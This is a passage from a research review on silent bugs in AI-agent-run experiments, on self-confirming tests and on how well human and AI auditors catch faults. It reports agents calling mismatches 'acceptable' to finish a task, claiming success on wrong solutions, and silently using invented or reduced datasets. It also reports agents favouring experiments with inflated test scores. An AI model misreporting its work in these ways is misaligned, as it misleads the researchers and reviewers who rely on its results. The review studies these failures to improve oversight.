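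To check whether bugs are giving useful methods low scores, each agent could start with a published method already known to work on the model it is training. A score near zero would then point to a fault in the agent's code or the evaluator. This check wouldn't catch bugs in later programs, so the team could also pick 60 low-scoring methods at random and have someone else implement them from their descriptions. If none of the 60 did substantially better, probably fewer than 5% of the low-scoring methods are good ones that scored badly because of a bug. At half an hour each, the 60 training runs would take about 30 hours on one GPU, plus time to write and evaluate the new versions.

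## Why agents do not notice their own errors

In most of the cases described so far, someone other than the agent found the bug, although the agent was better placed than any reviewer to find it, since it wrote the code and saw all the output. Agents do catch some of their own bugs, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with the wrong coefficient in its quantum simulation. There is evidence that agents sometimes miss a bug because nothing they see looks wrong, and sometimes because they see a warning sign and misjudge it.

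### Eight scientific-software projects

The OpenAI field report by Li and colleagues, which includes the agent that misread disabled code in STAR, describes eight projects in which developers used coding agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite scientific software. In most of them, the new code had to match the output of an older program, so it is possible to compare an agent's opinion of its work with something close to the right answer.

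Philip Ewels of the software company Seqera had an agent combine 15 tools for checking the quality of RNA data into a single program, RustQC. The agent's mistakes were mostly small differences from the original tools in numbers or formatting, and they almost never caused crashes. According to Ewels, the agent was nearly always aware of these differences but called them "acceptable" or "scientifically valid" to try to complete the task. He therefore ran a standard analysis pipeline with the original tools, as a reference, and again with RustQC. An automatic comparison flagged every changed value, column, header or file name. The first version took days, and matching the originals took another month. Some of the differences may have been harmless, but an agent that decides how much difference is acceptable after seeing the results can excuse almost any error.

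By contrast, an audit of HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into real DNA data, reported an error that did not exist. The audit checked whether the edited data were balanced between the two strands of DNA, and the way it drew its reduced sample caused the false alarm. The agents responded by changing the GPU code, which had been correct. A test can fail because either the code or the test is wrong, and people had to work out that the test was at fault. The team's main safeguard was to run HelixForge and the older tool on the same donor, region, mutations and random seeds, so that differences in the results would come from the new code.

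The agent rewriting STAR got stuck when about 90% of its results matched the original. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one made the agreement worse, and the agent then undid the fix. James Ferguson and his collaborators got past this by tracing the two programs side by side. They let the agent add debug output to both and followed individual RNA fragments through each until the programs diverged. They also told the agent to accept temporary drops in agreement. One recurring error was a `>=` where STAR has `>`, which changed the result only occasionally.

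The finished program agreed with STAR in more than 99.8% of cases on 10,000 fragments of yeast RNA, but the comparison covered only five output fields. Trials in a full pipeline revealed errors outside those fields, including an offset of 33 in the quality scores that doubled the reported average.

An agent was asked to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes. Its early proposals suited only the small dataset it was developing on. For example, it suggested fixing the size of data structures to fit that dataset. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI, who was in charge of the work, tested the promising versions on a separate, much larger dataset and rejected any that changed the order of the assembled pieces. The best version was 25.1% faster on the larger dataset and 14.7% faster on real human data.

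Even with a reference, a loose comparison can miss serious faults. Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho used an agent to rewrite bayesm, a statistics package, and then add two extensions. The first version of one extension produced predictions that had a 0.991 correlation with the original method's. But correlation ignores scale, so doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. For 11 of the 14 coefficients, the average differed from the original's by more than the project's tolerance. The agent had replaced an adjustment that adapts to each coefficient with one fixed constant.

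The other extension was a sampling method that should take large steps for parameters with a wide range of plausible values and small steps for the rest. The agent's code did the reverse because it used one divided by the variance instead of the variance. The first tests still passed because all their parameters had about the same spread. Every step was therefore wrong by the same factor, and an automatic step-size adjustment compensated. The fault became visible only in a model where one parameter had about nine times the spread of the others.

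In the HI.SIM project, people did almost nothing after writing the first prompt. The agent built its own tests and made a DNA data simulator about 31% faster. Its changes had to leave the output byte-for-byte identical, so it could not dismiss any difference as acceptable. This suggests that agents can check their own work when the criterion is exact, though the agent also chose the test cases.

The field report is a retrospective by developers, not a controlled study. The contributors described their own finished projects, and some of these contributors work for OpenAI. Li and colleagues did not rerun every benchmark, and nobody counted how many of their own errors the agents caught. The report is good evidence that these misjudgments happen, but it can't show how often.

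### The same failure on every run

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often an agent repeatedly fails a task without any visible sign of trouble. Four models each made five attempts at each of 50 Python bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An attempt appears successful if the agent submits a patch, a proposed code change. The project's tests then determine whether the patch works. Mehta calls a task a silent semantic failure if the agent submits a patch in all five attempts and none of the patches passes the tests.

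The silent semantic failure rate is the share of a model's failed runs that come from such tasks:

rate = 5 × (tasks with five patches and no pass) / (all runs that did not pass).

GPT-5 had 19 such tasks and 139 failed runs, so its rate is 95/139, or 68%.

| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed | Silent semantic failures (of 50 tasks) | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
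| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Mehta describes Gemini's failures as more honest because it often submitted nothing. But in the example Mehta gives, Gemini repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit, which isn't the same as recognizing that it couldn't solve the problem. Still, an operator would have seen that something was wrong.

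People often guard against random errors by running a model several times and taking the majority answer. If each of five runs has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the model misreads the same 20% of tasks in the same way on every run, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, and the wrong answers look especially trustworthy because they are unanimous. Mehta's figures for voting measure whether the agent submitted a patch, not whether it was correct, but the main results still show a limit on what voting could achieve. GPT-5 passed at least once on 31 of the 50 tasks, so even a perfect method of choosing among its five patches for each task would have solved only 62%. If its failures had been independent and equally likely on every task, it would have failed all five runs on about three tasks instead of 19.

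The evidence that the agents made the same mistake each time is weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of GPT-5's five patches for a silently failed task had an average similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. But patches for the same bug usually edit the same part of the code, whether they are right or wrong. GPT-5's patches had an average similarity of 0.29 over all tasks, so if this figure uses the same measure as the 0.27, its failed patches were no more alike than its others. Tests that wrongly reject correct patches would also produce five failures in a row.

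In one example, the Astropy library silently converted a certain kind of table column. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but Claude kept it and added a warning that the behavior would change in future. Claude did this on all five runs, and GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

Simple prompts barely helped. Requiring GPT-5 to first state its understanding of the bug raised its pass rate from 44.4% to 46.0%. Requiring it to first write a test that failed because of the bug lowered the rate to 44.0%, although silent semantic failures fell from 19 to 16.

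Mehta also gave the agents ten tasks in which the bug had already been fixed, along with the original bug report. All four models edited the correct code in 60–90% of their runs. The HelixForge agents did much the same after the false alarm. In both cases, the agents received a claim that the code was faulty and changed the code when they should have questioned the claim.

The study covers 50 tasks, one programming language and one simple scaffold, and three of the four models date from 2025. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats it as directional evidence, not a general estimate of how often agents fail. The tasks were also repairs to existing software, not experiments.

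### Repeated errors in a clinical analysis

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent for Clinical Data Analysis* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, found repeated errors in work closer to research. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on public data from 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and compared the model's results with the published analysis. In nine runs, the model wrote and carried out an analysis plan. In another nine, it received a detailed plan, and in a further nine, it only proposed research questions.

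One analysis of how soon eyes reached good vision should have included 5,978 eyes, but in seven of the nine runs without a detailed plan, the model included only 5,794. Wu, Fu and colleagues traced the missing 184 to code that used "less than" where the original analysis used "at most". The instructions had not specified the boundary, so the error was more a poor default than a departure from the plan. A majority vote across the runs would have chosen the wrong group. The main result did not reveal the problem either, because the median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years with either group.

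The detailed plan mostly fixed the boundary, but another error appeared. The plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the regression formula, with the reason, but according to the study, all eight completed runs put it in. In four of them, the estimated hazard ratio for initial vision, which should have been 1.434, was 12–15% too low. The other four estimates were close to the published value despite the same mistake.

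One run had a bug that reversed the direction of a result, so eyes with better vision at the start appeared to keep good vision for a shorter time. The model's summary called this paradoxical and reported it as a finding, whereas a clinician would probably have checked the code first.

None of the original runs tested whether the data met the main assumption of the regression, though the model carried out such tests in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers later asked for them. The published analysis did not meet that assumption either, so even a perfect reproduction would have had the same weakness.

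The study shows more directly than Mehta's similarity scores that a model can repeat a specific coding error across independent sessions. It used only one dataset and one model, so it can't show how common such errors are.

### Clean exits and swallowed errors

Agents may miss their own mistakes because they assume that code works if it runs without errors. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on tasks in business-management software, which raised an error for a wrong field name but not for a bad business decision. The agent almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. In one case, it invented a requirement to put damaged circuit boards in the fridge and wrote code that followed it. The paper's plausible but conjectural explanation is that training causes this behavior, because models learn to code from clear signals such as passing tests and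 scripts that finish.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) measured this overconfidence by having agents estimate the chance that a coding attempt would succeed or had succeeded. All three models overestimated their success rates, which were between 22% and 35%. However, causes other than a clean exit could also produce overconfidence, and it isn't universal. In the RECLAIM benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed fewer successes than it had. A clean exit also can't fully explain the RustQC case, because the agent had seen the differences and dismissed them.

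Sometimes the code hides an error from the agent. A fallback catches the error and continues with a substitute, such as an empty list when a file won't load. The script then finishes normally, and the log shows no sign of the problem. An early version of HelixForge mishandled overlapping mutations and produced plausible but incorrect genomes. The team fixed this by making the program stop with an error whenever it couldn't insert a mutation safely. Ewels also had to push his agent to make the code raise an error on unsupported cases instead of returning a wrong answer.

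Fallbacks can certainly hide errors because of how they work, but it is unknown how many silent bugs they cause. The evidence consists of developers' accounts and individual cases, such as the text generator that answered from memory when its search failed.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

Agents often write the tests for their own code, so an agent that misunderstands the task can put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the expected answers. Ferguson saw this while developing svb, a data-compression library. The agent's tests passed and looked plausible but were not valid, and he found the errors by reading the code.

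This explanation has the most measurements behind it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote unit tests after seeing code that contained a bug. Only 2.98% of the tests exposed the bug by failing on the faulty version and passing on the corrected one. Others did the opposite, so they would have flagged a correct repair as a mistake. Reasoning models tended to write more of these misleading tests than other models. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that code coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests run, was only weakly related to bug detection when models had written the tests from buggy code.

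Hiding the code from the model doesn't solve the problem, because the model can still misread the specification. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from a specification alone. It then ran each suite on a correct program written by people and on wrong programs that the same model had written for the same request. A good suite would pass the correct program and fail all the wrong ones.

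| Model | Suites failing the model's own wrong programs | Suites not passing the correct human program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.0% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 50.8% | 69.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | 64.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.5% | 57.8% |

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the tests rejected the correct human program more often than the model's own wrong ones, as one would expect if a model's code and tests share the same assumptions. But the wrong programs came from only 7 to 20 repositories per model, so the figures in the middle column are very uncertain (for Fable 5, the 95% interval is 1% to 29%). The two columns also cover different sets of repositories, and a suite can reject a correct program by requiring details that the specification left open.

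*Coding Triangle* (2025) suggests that wrong expected outputs weaken model-written tests more than badly chosen inputs do. When models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, their solutions passed these tests up to 40% more often than they passed the real tests. When the models wrote only the inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the gap was at most 5%. The inputs weren't chosen in quite the same way in both cases, and the models are now old. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults even when the models were given a description of the correct behavior and inputs known to trigger the faults, which also suggests that the expected outputs were the larger problem.

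Tests written by the same model that wrote the code are still worth running. In *Coding Triangle*, they caught some wrong solutions, and most of GLM-5.2's wrong programs failed its own test suites. But passing such tests is weak evidence that code is correct unless the expected answers come from somewhere else, such as the original tools in the RustQC project. Review by a different model may also help, since the developers of one project in the field report found that two agents caught different errors.

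### Expected numbers and welcome results

An agent testing a new idea often doesn't know roughly what number to expect. This probably explains some missed bugs, but nobody has tested it by giving some agents an expected value and withholding it from others.

The clinical study suggests that having the published number available isn't enough for an agent to notice an error. In separate sessions, Claude could recall the published total of 5,978 eyes and the hazard ratio of 1.43, but its summaries still reported the wrong values from its own runs. This is weak evidence, because the analysis prompts never mentioned the published paper, and the recall may have come from a web search. A clearer case is the RECLAIM agent, which printed its own baseline score beside the paper's, seven points higher, and carried on. In the field report, expected values were useful because people required the comparison.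 MHCflurry's developers, for example, would not accept a new version of the immunology model until it reproduced 315 sets of old predictions within a small tolerance.

Agents may also look harder for bugs after a disappointing result than after a welcome one. This could distort published results even if bugs were equally likely to raise or lower a method's score. Suppose 100 bugs raise the score and 100 lower it, and an agent finds 80% of those that lower it but only 20% of those that raise it. Of the 100 bugs that remain, 80 make the method look better than it is.

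The evidence for this uneven scrutiny is anecdotal. The agent rewriting STAR undid correct fixes because they lowered the agreement score. In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent found a statistical error after a second model seemed to reverse its earlier finding. Neither case shows what the agent would have done if the numbers had moved the other way. A fair test would be to plant pairs of bugs of similar size and difficulty, one raising the score and the other lowering it, and count how often agents find each kind.

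## What reviewers miss when they see only the paper

If an agent overlooks a bug in its own experiment, the next chance to find it is usually peer review. Journals and conferences mostly judge the finished paper and only occasionally look at the code. Automated reviewers also generally read only the paper, as Sakana's did when it overlooked the flawed results in the Siegen test. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much this matters by having an auditor judge the same projects twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code and trace logs as well.

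### Four faults, 200 projects each

The projects came from AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, another research agent that can go from a literature review to a finished report without help. Both worked on a puzzle that Luo and colleagues invented so that no model could have seen it in training. Each item is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

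The auditor looked for four faults:

- inappropriate benchmark selection, such as choosing easy datasets to test a method on
- data leakage, where information from the test set gets into training
- metric misuse, meaning a choice of metrics that flatters the result
- post-hoc selection bias, where an agent tries several methods on the test set and reports only the best.

For each fault, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 examples, half with the fault and half without. They used natural cases where they could, and planted the fault by hand where these were rare or absent, as with data leakage and metric misuse. To plant a leak, for example, they changed an agent's code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the logs to match.

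The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. In one condition it received the task description, the paper and a list of signs to look for. In the other it also received the logs and the code. It answered yes or no for each project and gave its reasons.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | F1, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | F1, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 0.61 | 72.5% | 0.76 |
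| Data leakage | 45.5% | 0.46 | 80.0% | 0.81 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 0.45 | 73.5% | 0.74 |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 0.41 | 70.0% | 0.69 |
| Overall | 51.4% | 0.48 | 74.0% | 0.75 |

A coin toss would be 50% accurate, so this auditor got almost no useful information from the paper alone. The F1 scores are harder to interpret, because an auditor that flagged every project would get 0.67.

Even with access to all the material, the auditor was not very reliable. It found 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 20 of 100 submissions were faulty, it would flag about 16 of them and 24 of the 80 sound ones, so most of the submissions it flagged would be sound.

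Two details of the analysis look wrong. Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four faults, but for benchmark selection the auditor's correct answers rose from 115 to 145 out of 200, and Fisher's exact test, which they say they used, gives about 0.002. That is still strong evidence of an improvement. The second problem may be a silent bug. The printed prompt for post-hoc selection bias describes that fault correctly, but its final question is whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received this version, it was answering the wrong question in a quarter of the experiment, which might help explain why it found the fewest faults there. The mistake could also exist only in the appendix. Readers would not suspect it from the results table and can find it only because the paper includes the prompts.

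### How a wrong metric reads in prose

Metric misuse is the closest of the four to a silent bug, because the code runs properly and produces a number that doesn't measure what the experiment is about. To study it, Luo and colleagues invented two versions of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy (SWA) gives more weight to rows with more kinds of shape:

SWA = Σ C(Sᵢ) · rightᵢ / Σ C(Sᵢ)

Here C(Sᵢ) is the number of distinct shapes in row i, from 1 to 4, and rightᵢ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. Color-weighted accuracy (CWA) uses the number of distinct colors instead. Neither metric is better in principle, but their scores can be made to differ. When Luo and colleagues gave wrong labels to 30% of the test rows that had all four shapes, a simple baseline model scored 68.0% on SWA and 71.5% on CWA, so an agent trying to look good would report CWA.

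The agents did not consistently choose the more flattering metric, but their choices were still poor. When the prompt listed SWA first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, even when it was less flattering than CWA. When the prompt listed CWA first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. AI Scientist-v2 reported neither in 16 of its 40 runs and used others, such as the F1 score, the training loss or a metric of its own.

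A substituted metric can look sound in the paper. A paper that reports a classifier's F1 score is using a standard metric and probably defines it correctly. The choice is wrong only because the task called for a different metric, and a conference reviewer normally doesn't see the task description. The auditor saw the description even in the paper-only condition, but it flagged 42% of the papers with metric misuse and 44% of those without.

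A metric with the right name and the wrong formula is even harder to catch. Suppose the evaluation script should count the distinct shapes in each row with `len(set(shapes))`, but the agent leaves out `set`, so the script counts repeats too. If all rows have the same length, they all get the same weight, and the reported SWA is just ordinary accuracy. For the baseline model above, that would be 71.5% instead of 68.0%. A reviewer would see a plausible score and a correct description of shape-weighted accuracy as a metric that emphasizes rows with more kinds of shape.

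If the script made the same mistake when computing CWA, SWA and CWA would be identical, and an attentive reader might wonder why. A paper that reported only SWA would give readers no clue, but anyone with the code could see the mistake in a single line.

The experiment by Luo and colleagues provides little evidence about bugs like this one. Under its instructions for metric misuse, the auditor checks whether the metrics suit the research goal and whether the agent left out unfavorable ones, used metrics consistently and justified the choice. The 73.5% therefore mainly measures how well the auditor recognized a questionable choice of metric. The auditor might do much better or worse on a faulty formula.

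### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults can be unusually easy to find. A training set that contains the whole test set is obvious to anyone who reads the code, but natural leaks are often subtler.

Planted bugs can be unusually hard to find from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues describe changing the code and logs to plant a leak, but they don't mention changing the paper. If they left it as it was, it contained no trace of the leak, and reviewers who saw only the paper could not have done better than chance. The low score for leakage would then result from the study's design. A real leak usually raises the reported accuracy, which may alert a reviewer.

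Some natural faults in the same study did distort the numbers. To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Since no model can predict a random flip, accuracy on the full test set should stay near or below 80% or 70%, respectively. AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.5% in another. It had used only part of the data or generated its own, although its prompt included a script for loading the real dataset. It had not trained on the test set. Readers who didn't know about the flipped labels would have seen a reported gain of 20 to 30 points over the previous best.

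Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper mentioned it. In one, it invented a dataset and scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling, so even a reader who knew the ceiling would have suspected nothing. The reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping, which makes this an unreported shortcut rather than a bug.

The logs also show what an agent tried and discarded. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and vice versa. AI Scientist-v2 then chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems therefore favor experiments with inflated test scores, and the paper reports only the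 one selected.

### What human reviewers find

The best evidence on human reviewers comes from medicine. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues analyzed a randomized trial of reviewer training at the journal BMJ, first reported in their *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They sent 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that in an experiment of this kind, nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one of the nine.

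The error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomization, a flaw in how the study assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Training made little difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that it may improve error detection only slightly.

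These reviewers missed errors that were visible in the text. Adding reviewers makes such errors more likely to be caught. If each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of three notices it is 66%, though the real figure is probably lower because reviewers tend to notice the same things. But adding reviewers who see only the paper doesn't help catch a silent bug that leaves no trace in it, because each has zero chance of noticing it.

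Human reviewers who know the subject well can still catch a bug if it produces an implausible result, such as the recommender that improved because its experimenter used fewer folds.

### Oversight at every stage

Shah presented the findings at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report from the magazine *Science*, includes responses from developers of both systems. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, says the findings are worth taking seriously and that AI scientists already come with "plenty of disclaimers" about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who co-developed the AI Scientist, says his team doesn't advocate publishing the output as it is.

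Some of the coverage is harsher than the paper. Library Learning Space (2026) uses the phrase "making up data", which could suggest that the agents typed in results. Luo and colleagues describe agents that ran real computations on datasets they had generated or cut down, but didn't always say they had done so.

The developers' reply reasonably describes how people should use these systems. Luo and colleagues ran them without anyone checking the intermediate steps. But catching a silent bug requires reading the code and logs, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and researchers under pressure to publish may not do it.

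The time available for checking also doesn't grow with the number of papers. Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, say that producing a plausible paper now takes 30 minutes. At that rate, one agent could write 16 papers in an eight-hour day, while a person could check only two if going through the code and logs of each project takes four hours.

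Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let groups of agents work for a few weeks on topics in optimization theory and physical science, and estimate that a full review of the output would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, so a backlog doesn't imply that the work is bad. They also have an easier job than someone reviewing experiments, because a proof assistant can check some of their results step by step.

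Checking AI output already takes up part of the time that AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. Among respondents whose work AI had sped up, 46% spent over a quarter of the saved time on verifying its output.

### What a submission must contain

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the full logs and code for research done by AI systems. They think logs help most with selective reporting and code helps with faulty implementations. This is plausible, but they only tested logs and code together.

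Which material a reviewer needs depends on the bug:

| Material | What it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All the code that ran, with configuration files and library versions | Wrong losses and metrics, unused options, harmful defaults | The penalty that AI Scientist-v2 applied to the wrong layer |
| The data, or the script and seeds that generated them | Shifted labels, overlap between training and test sets | The arithmetic problems that appeared in both sets |
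| The prediction for every test item in every run | Miscalculated metrics, seeds that had no effect | The SWA script without `set` |
| The plan, as it stood before the first run | Missing or replaced parts of the method | The hard negatives left out of ColBERT |
| The raw trace log, including failed and discarded runs | Selective reporting, shortcuts, contaminated controls | The Kepler control agents that used the withheld tools |
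| The run and file behind each number in the paper | Real numbers in the wrong place | The baseline's fidelity of 0.9992, credited to the new method |

A statement about who did the work can't replace any of this. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* reports that Agents4Science, which also had a code audit, required every paper to detail how people and AI had collaborated at each stage. A reviewer may learn from such a statement which steps a person looked at, but not whether the code was right.

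The log is only useful if nobody has changed it. Luo and colleagues edited logs to match their planted faults, and an author or an agent with access to the files could edit them to hide a real fault. The harness should therefore write the log where the agent can't modify it. Reviewers also need the raw log rather than the agent's summary, since at Lossfunk the summaries were too optimistic and misled the agents that relied on them.

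Saved predictions are probably the most useful item in the table for their size. Five seeds on a 10,000-row test set produce only 50,000 predictions. With those and the test data, a reviewer could recompute SWA in seconds without using a GPU or reading the agent's code.

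## How well AI auditors find faults in experiment code

The auditor that reads an experiment's code and logs is often another AI model. The one that Luo and colleagues tested in 2025 found 78% of faults when it had both. Some auditors built on 2026 models find far more. Recall is the share of real faults an auditor finds. It means little without the false-flag rate, the share of correct code the auditor wrongly flags, because an auditor that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

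### Scientific code without its tests

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both rates on SciCode, a benchmark that splits research problems from 16 fields into steps. Each step is a function with numeric tests written by scientists. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the functions. A function counted as correct if it passed the tests and as defective if it failed them or timed out. The audit covered 81 defective functions and 150 correct ones.

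The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, saw the task text and the code but no tests. It read each function up to eight times and flagged it if any reading raised a serious objection. In one arm of the study, the task text opened with the whole research problem. In the other, it named the single step as the deliverable and gave the larger problem only as context.

| Task text | Readings | Defective functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
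|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 8 | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Single step | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Single step | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% |

The first row has the highest recall but is the least useful. The auditor sometimes objected that a function didn't solve the whole problem, which is also true of correct functions. Rewording the task lowered recall but widened the gap between the two rates from 19 points to 37 on the same code.

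Some of the 81 defective functions may have crashed, so they may not all be silent bugs. Another of Dong's experiments comes closer in this respect, because it used short, general-purpose Python functions that passed the tests their author had seen but failed a hidden set. Eight readings by the same auditor flagged 30.0% of the 110 defective functions and 16.0% of the correct ones. The 30.0% may overstate how often the auditor understood the fault. In one reading whose written findings survive, it commented on 9 of the 110 functions and described the actual failure in only 5 to 7.

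Results were much better in an astrophysics project whose team planted 65 defects in AI-written code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports that 47 of them reached an AI reviewer. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught 31 to 46 of the 47 and rejected 0 to 40 of 69 control changes with no planted defect. The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught the most defects but also rejected the most controls. Most of the objections to the controls were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so rejecting a control wasn't always a mistake.

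### Intentions nobody wrote down

Terra and Haiku each read every defective function eight times. In the single-step arm, 19 of the 81 defective functions went undetected in all sixteen readings. In the whole-problem arm, 7 did. Two models then judged whether the task text was enough to determine the right answer, and they agreed that it wasn't for 13 of the 19 and 4 of the 7.

Suppose a task is to compute the variance of three measurements, 2, 4 and 6. The squared distances from the mean add up to 8. Dividing by the number of measurements gives 2.67, and dividing by one less, as statisticians do when estimating from a sample, gives 4. A function that returns 2.67 fails if the hidden test requires 4, but an auditor has no grounds for calling it wrong if the task description specifies only "variance". More readings or a better model won't help. The auditor could flag the ambiguity, but it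 would then also have to flag correct functions with equally vague descriptions.

An audit compares code with a description, so it can't detect where the code departs from an intention that the description omits. For example, the instructions for the eye-disease analysis didn't say whether a cutoff meant "less than" or "at most". Research agents often choose such details themselves, and nobody may have decided which choice was right before the agent wrote the code.

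Dong's study also tested whether adding the missing information would help. A model added one rule to the descriptions of 32 of the general-purpose functions whose faults the auditor had missed and whose descriptions seemed incomplete. The auditor then correctly described the fault in 9 of the 32, compared with none when it had the original descriptions and none when a placebo of the same length replaced the rule. But the model had to guess each rule from the inputs that caused failures, and in 23 cases its guess contradicted the hidden tests. The auditor found none of those 23 faults. The nine successes came from only five problems, so the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

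Some of the escaped functions may not be faulty. Dong cites an expert audit of SciCode that found contradictory specifications and tests that reject correct solutions. Also, only models judged what the text settled, and one of them had run the study.

Knowing what code is meant to do can also mislead an auditor. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an autonomous run that searched for smaller sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. The program that scored candidates had its scale reversed. Every check missed the error because the auditor read the scoring rule as its author intended and reported the score a correct version would have given.

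### Silent bugs in the audit study

An AI agent running on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 designed, ran, analyzed and wrote up the audit study under Dong's direction. A model from another company, GPT-6 Astra, reviewed every report with access to the raw records. The study is therefore also an example of AI-run research reviewed by AI, and it too had silent bugs.

One fault was in the program that loaded the saved results for a comparison of auditors on the general-purpose functions. The program loaded one model's readings 4 to 8 as readings 1 to 5, and took another model's set of functions from an incomplete reading. Nothing crashed, but Astra found the fault in its first review, and the agent recomputed every figure that compared models from different families. The results on scientific code did not depend on this program.

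Astra missed a more serious bug. In the experiment with the added rules, the agent's script looked up each program by problem instead of by individual attempt, so the auditor did 384 readings of the wrong code. Every automatic check passed because the checks tested whether the code was the same in all conditions, and all conditions had the same wrong code. The agent noticed the bug while reading a rating sheet, when it saw a program that returned exactly what the tests were supposed to have rejected. It then had to repeat the readings.

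Dong concludes that Astra's reviews recomputed numbers reliably but did not interpret them reliably. The reports took between 3 and 21 rounds of review, and the second-to-last round always found something substantive. Nobody knows how many bugs remain, but the ones most likely to have been missed are those that look right to a language model.

### From 30% to 99% in eighteen months

The highest recall reported for an AI auditor comes from economics. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2026) needed a cheap way to check 1,000 AI-generated papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. They listed the types of error such papers can contain, called the list CRED, and measured what share of known errors of these types each model detects. The first reasoning models found about 30%. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and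 in July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

The 99% applies to the benchmark's "single-error pool", which apparently consists of papers with one known error each, since a separate test uses papers with two. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, which is common in agents' work. For example, the 17 faulty runs in the ABE-Ralph audit had 33 faults in total.

Sol's 99% recall has no matching figure for precision, the share of an auditor's flags that point to real errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision by having an expert judge the findings, but they tested Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they set up that test. Sol may be just as precise, or it may have gained its last few points of recall by flagging more, as the same company's GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have done in the astrophysics project.

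The errors in a pool with exactly one known error per paper were probably planted, and it's unclear how well results on planted errors carry over to natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in research papers, warns that they may not resemble natural errors and that nobody knows which errors are common in published work. Someone has to think of an error before planting it, and thinking of it is often the hard part of finding a silent bug. A careful reader can see a planted error in a policy paper if, for example, the conclusion doesn't follow from the table above it, but a paper can be perfectly consistent even when the script behind it ignores its augmentation option.

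In Dong's study, the auditor flagged 90 of 92 functions with planted faults, but only 33 of the 110 that the model had got wrong by itself. The gap of 68 percentage points is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't prove that planted faults are easier to find, because the two sets came from different problems.

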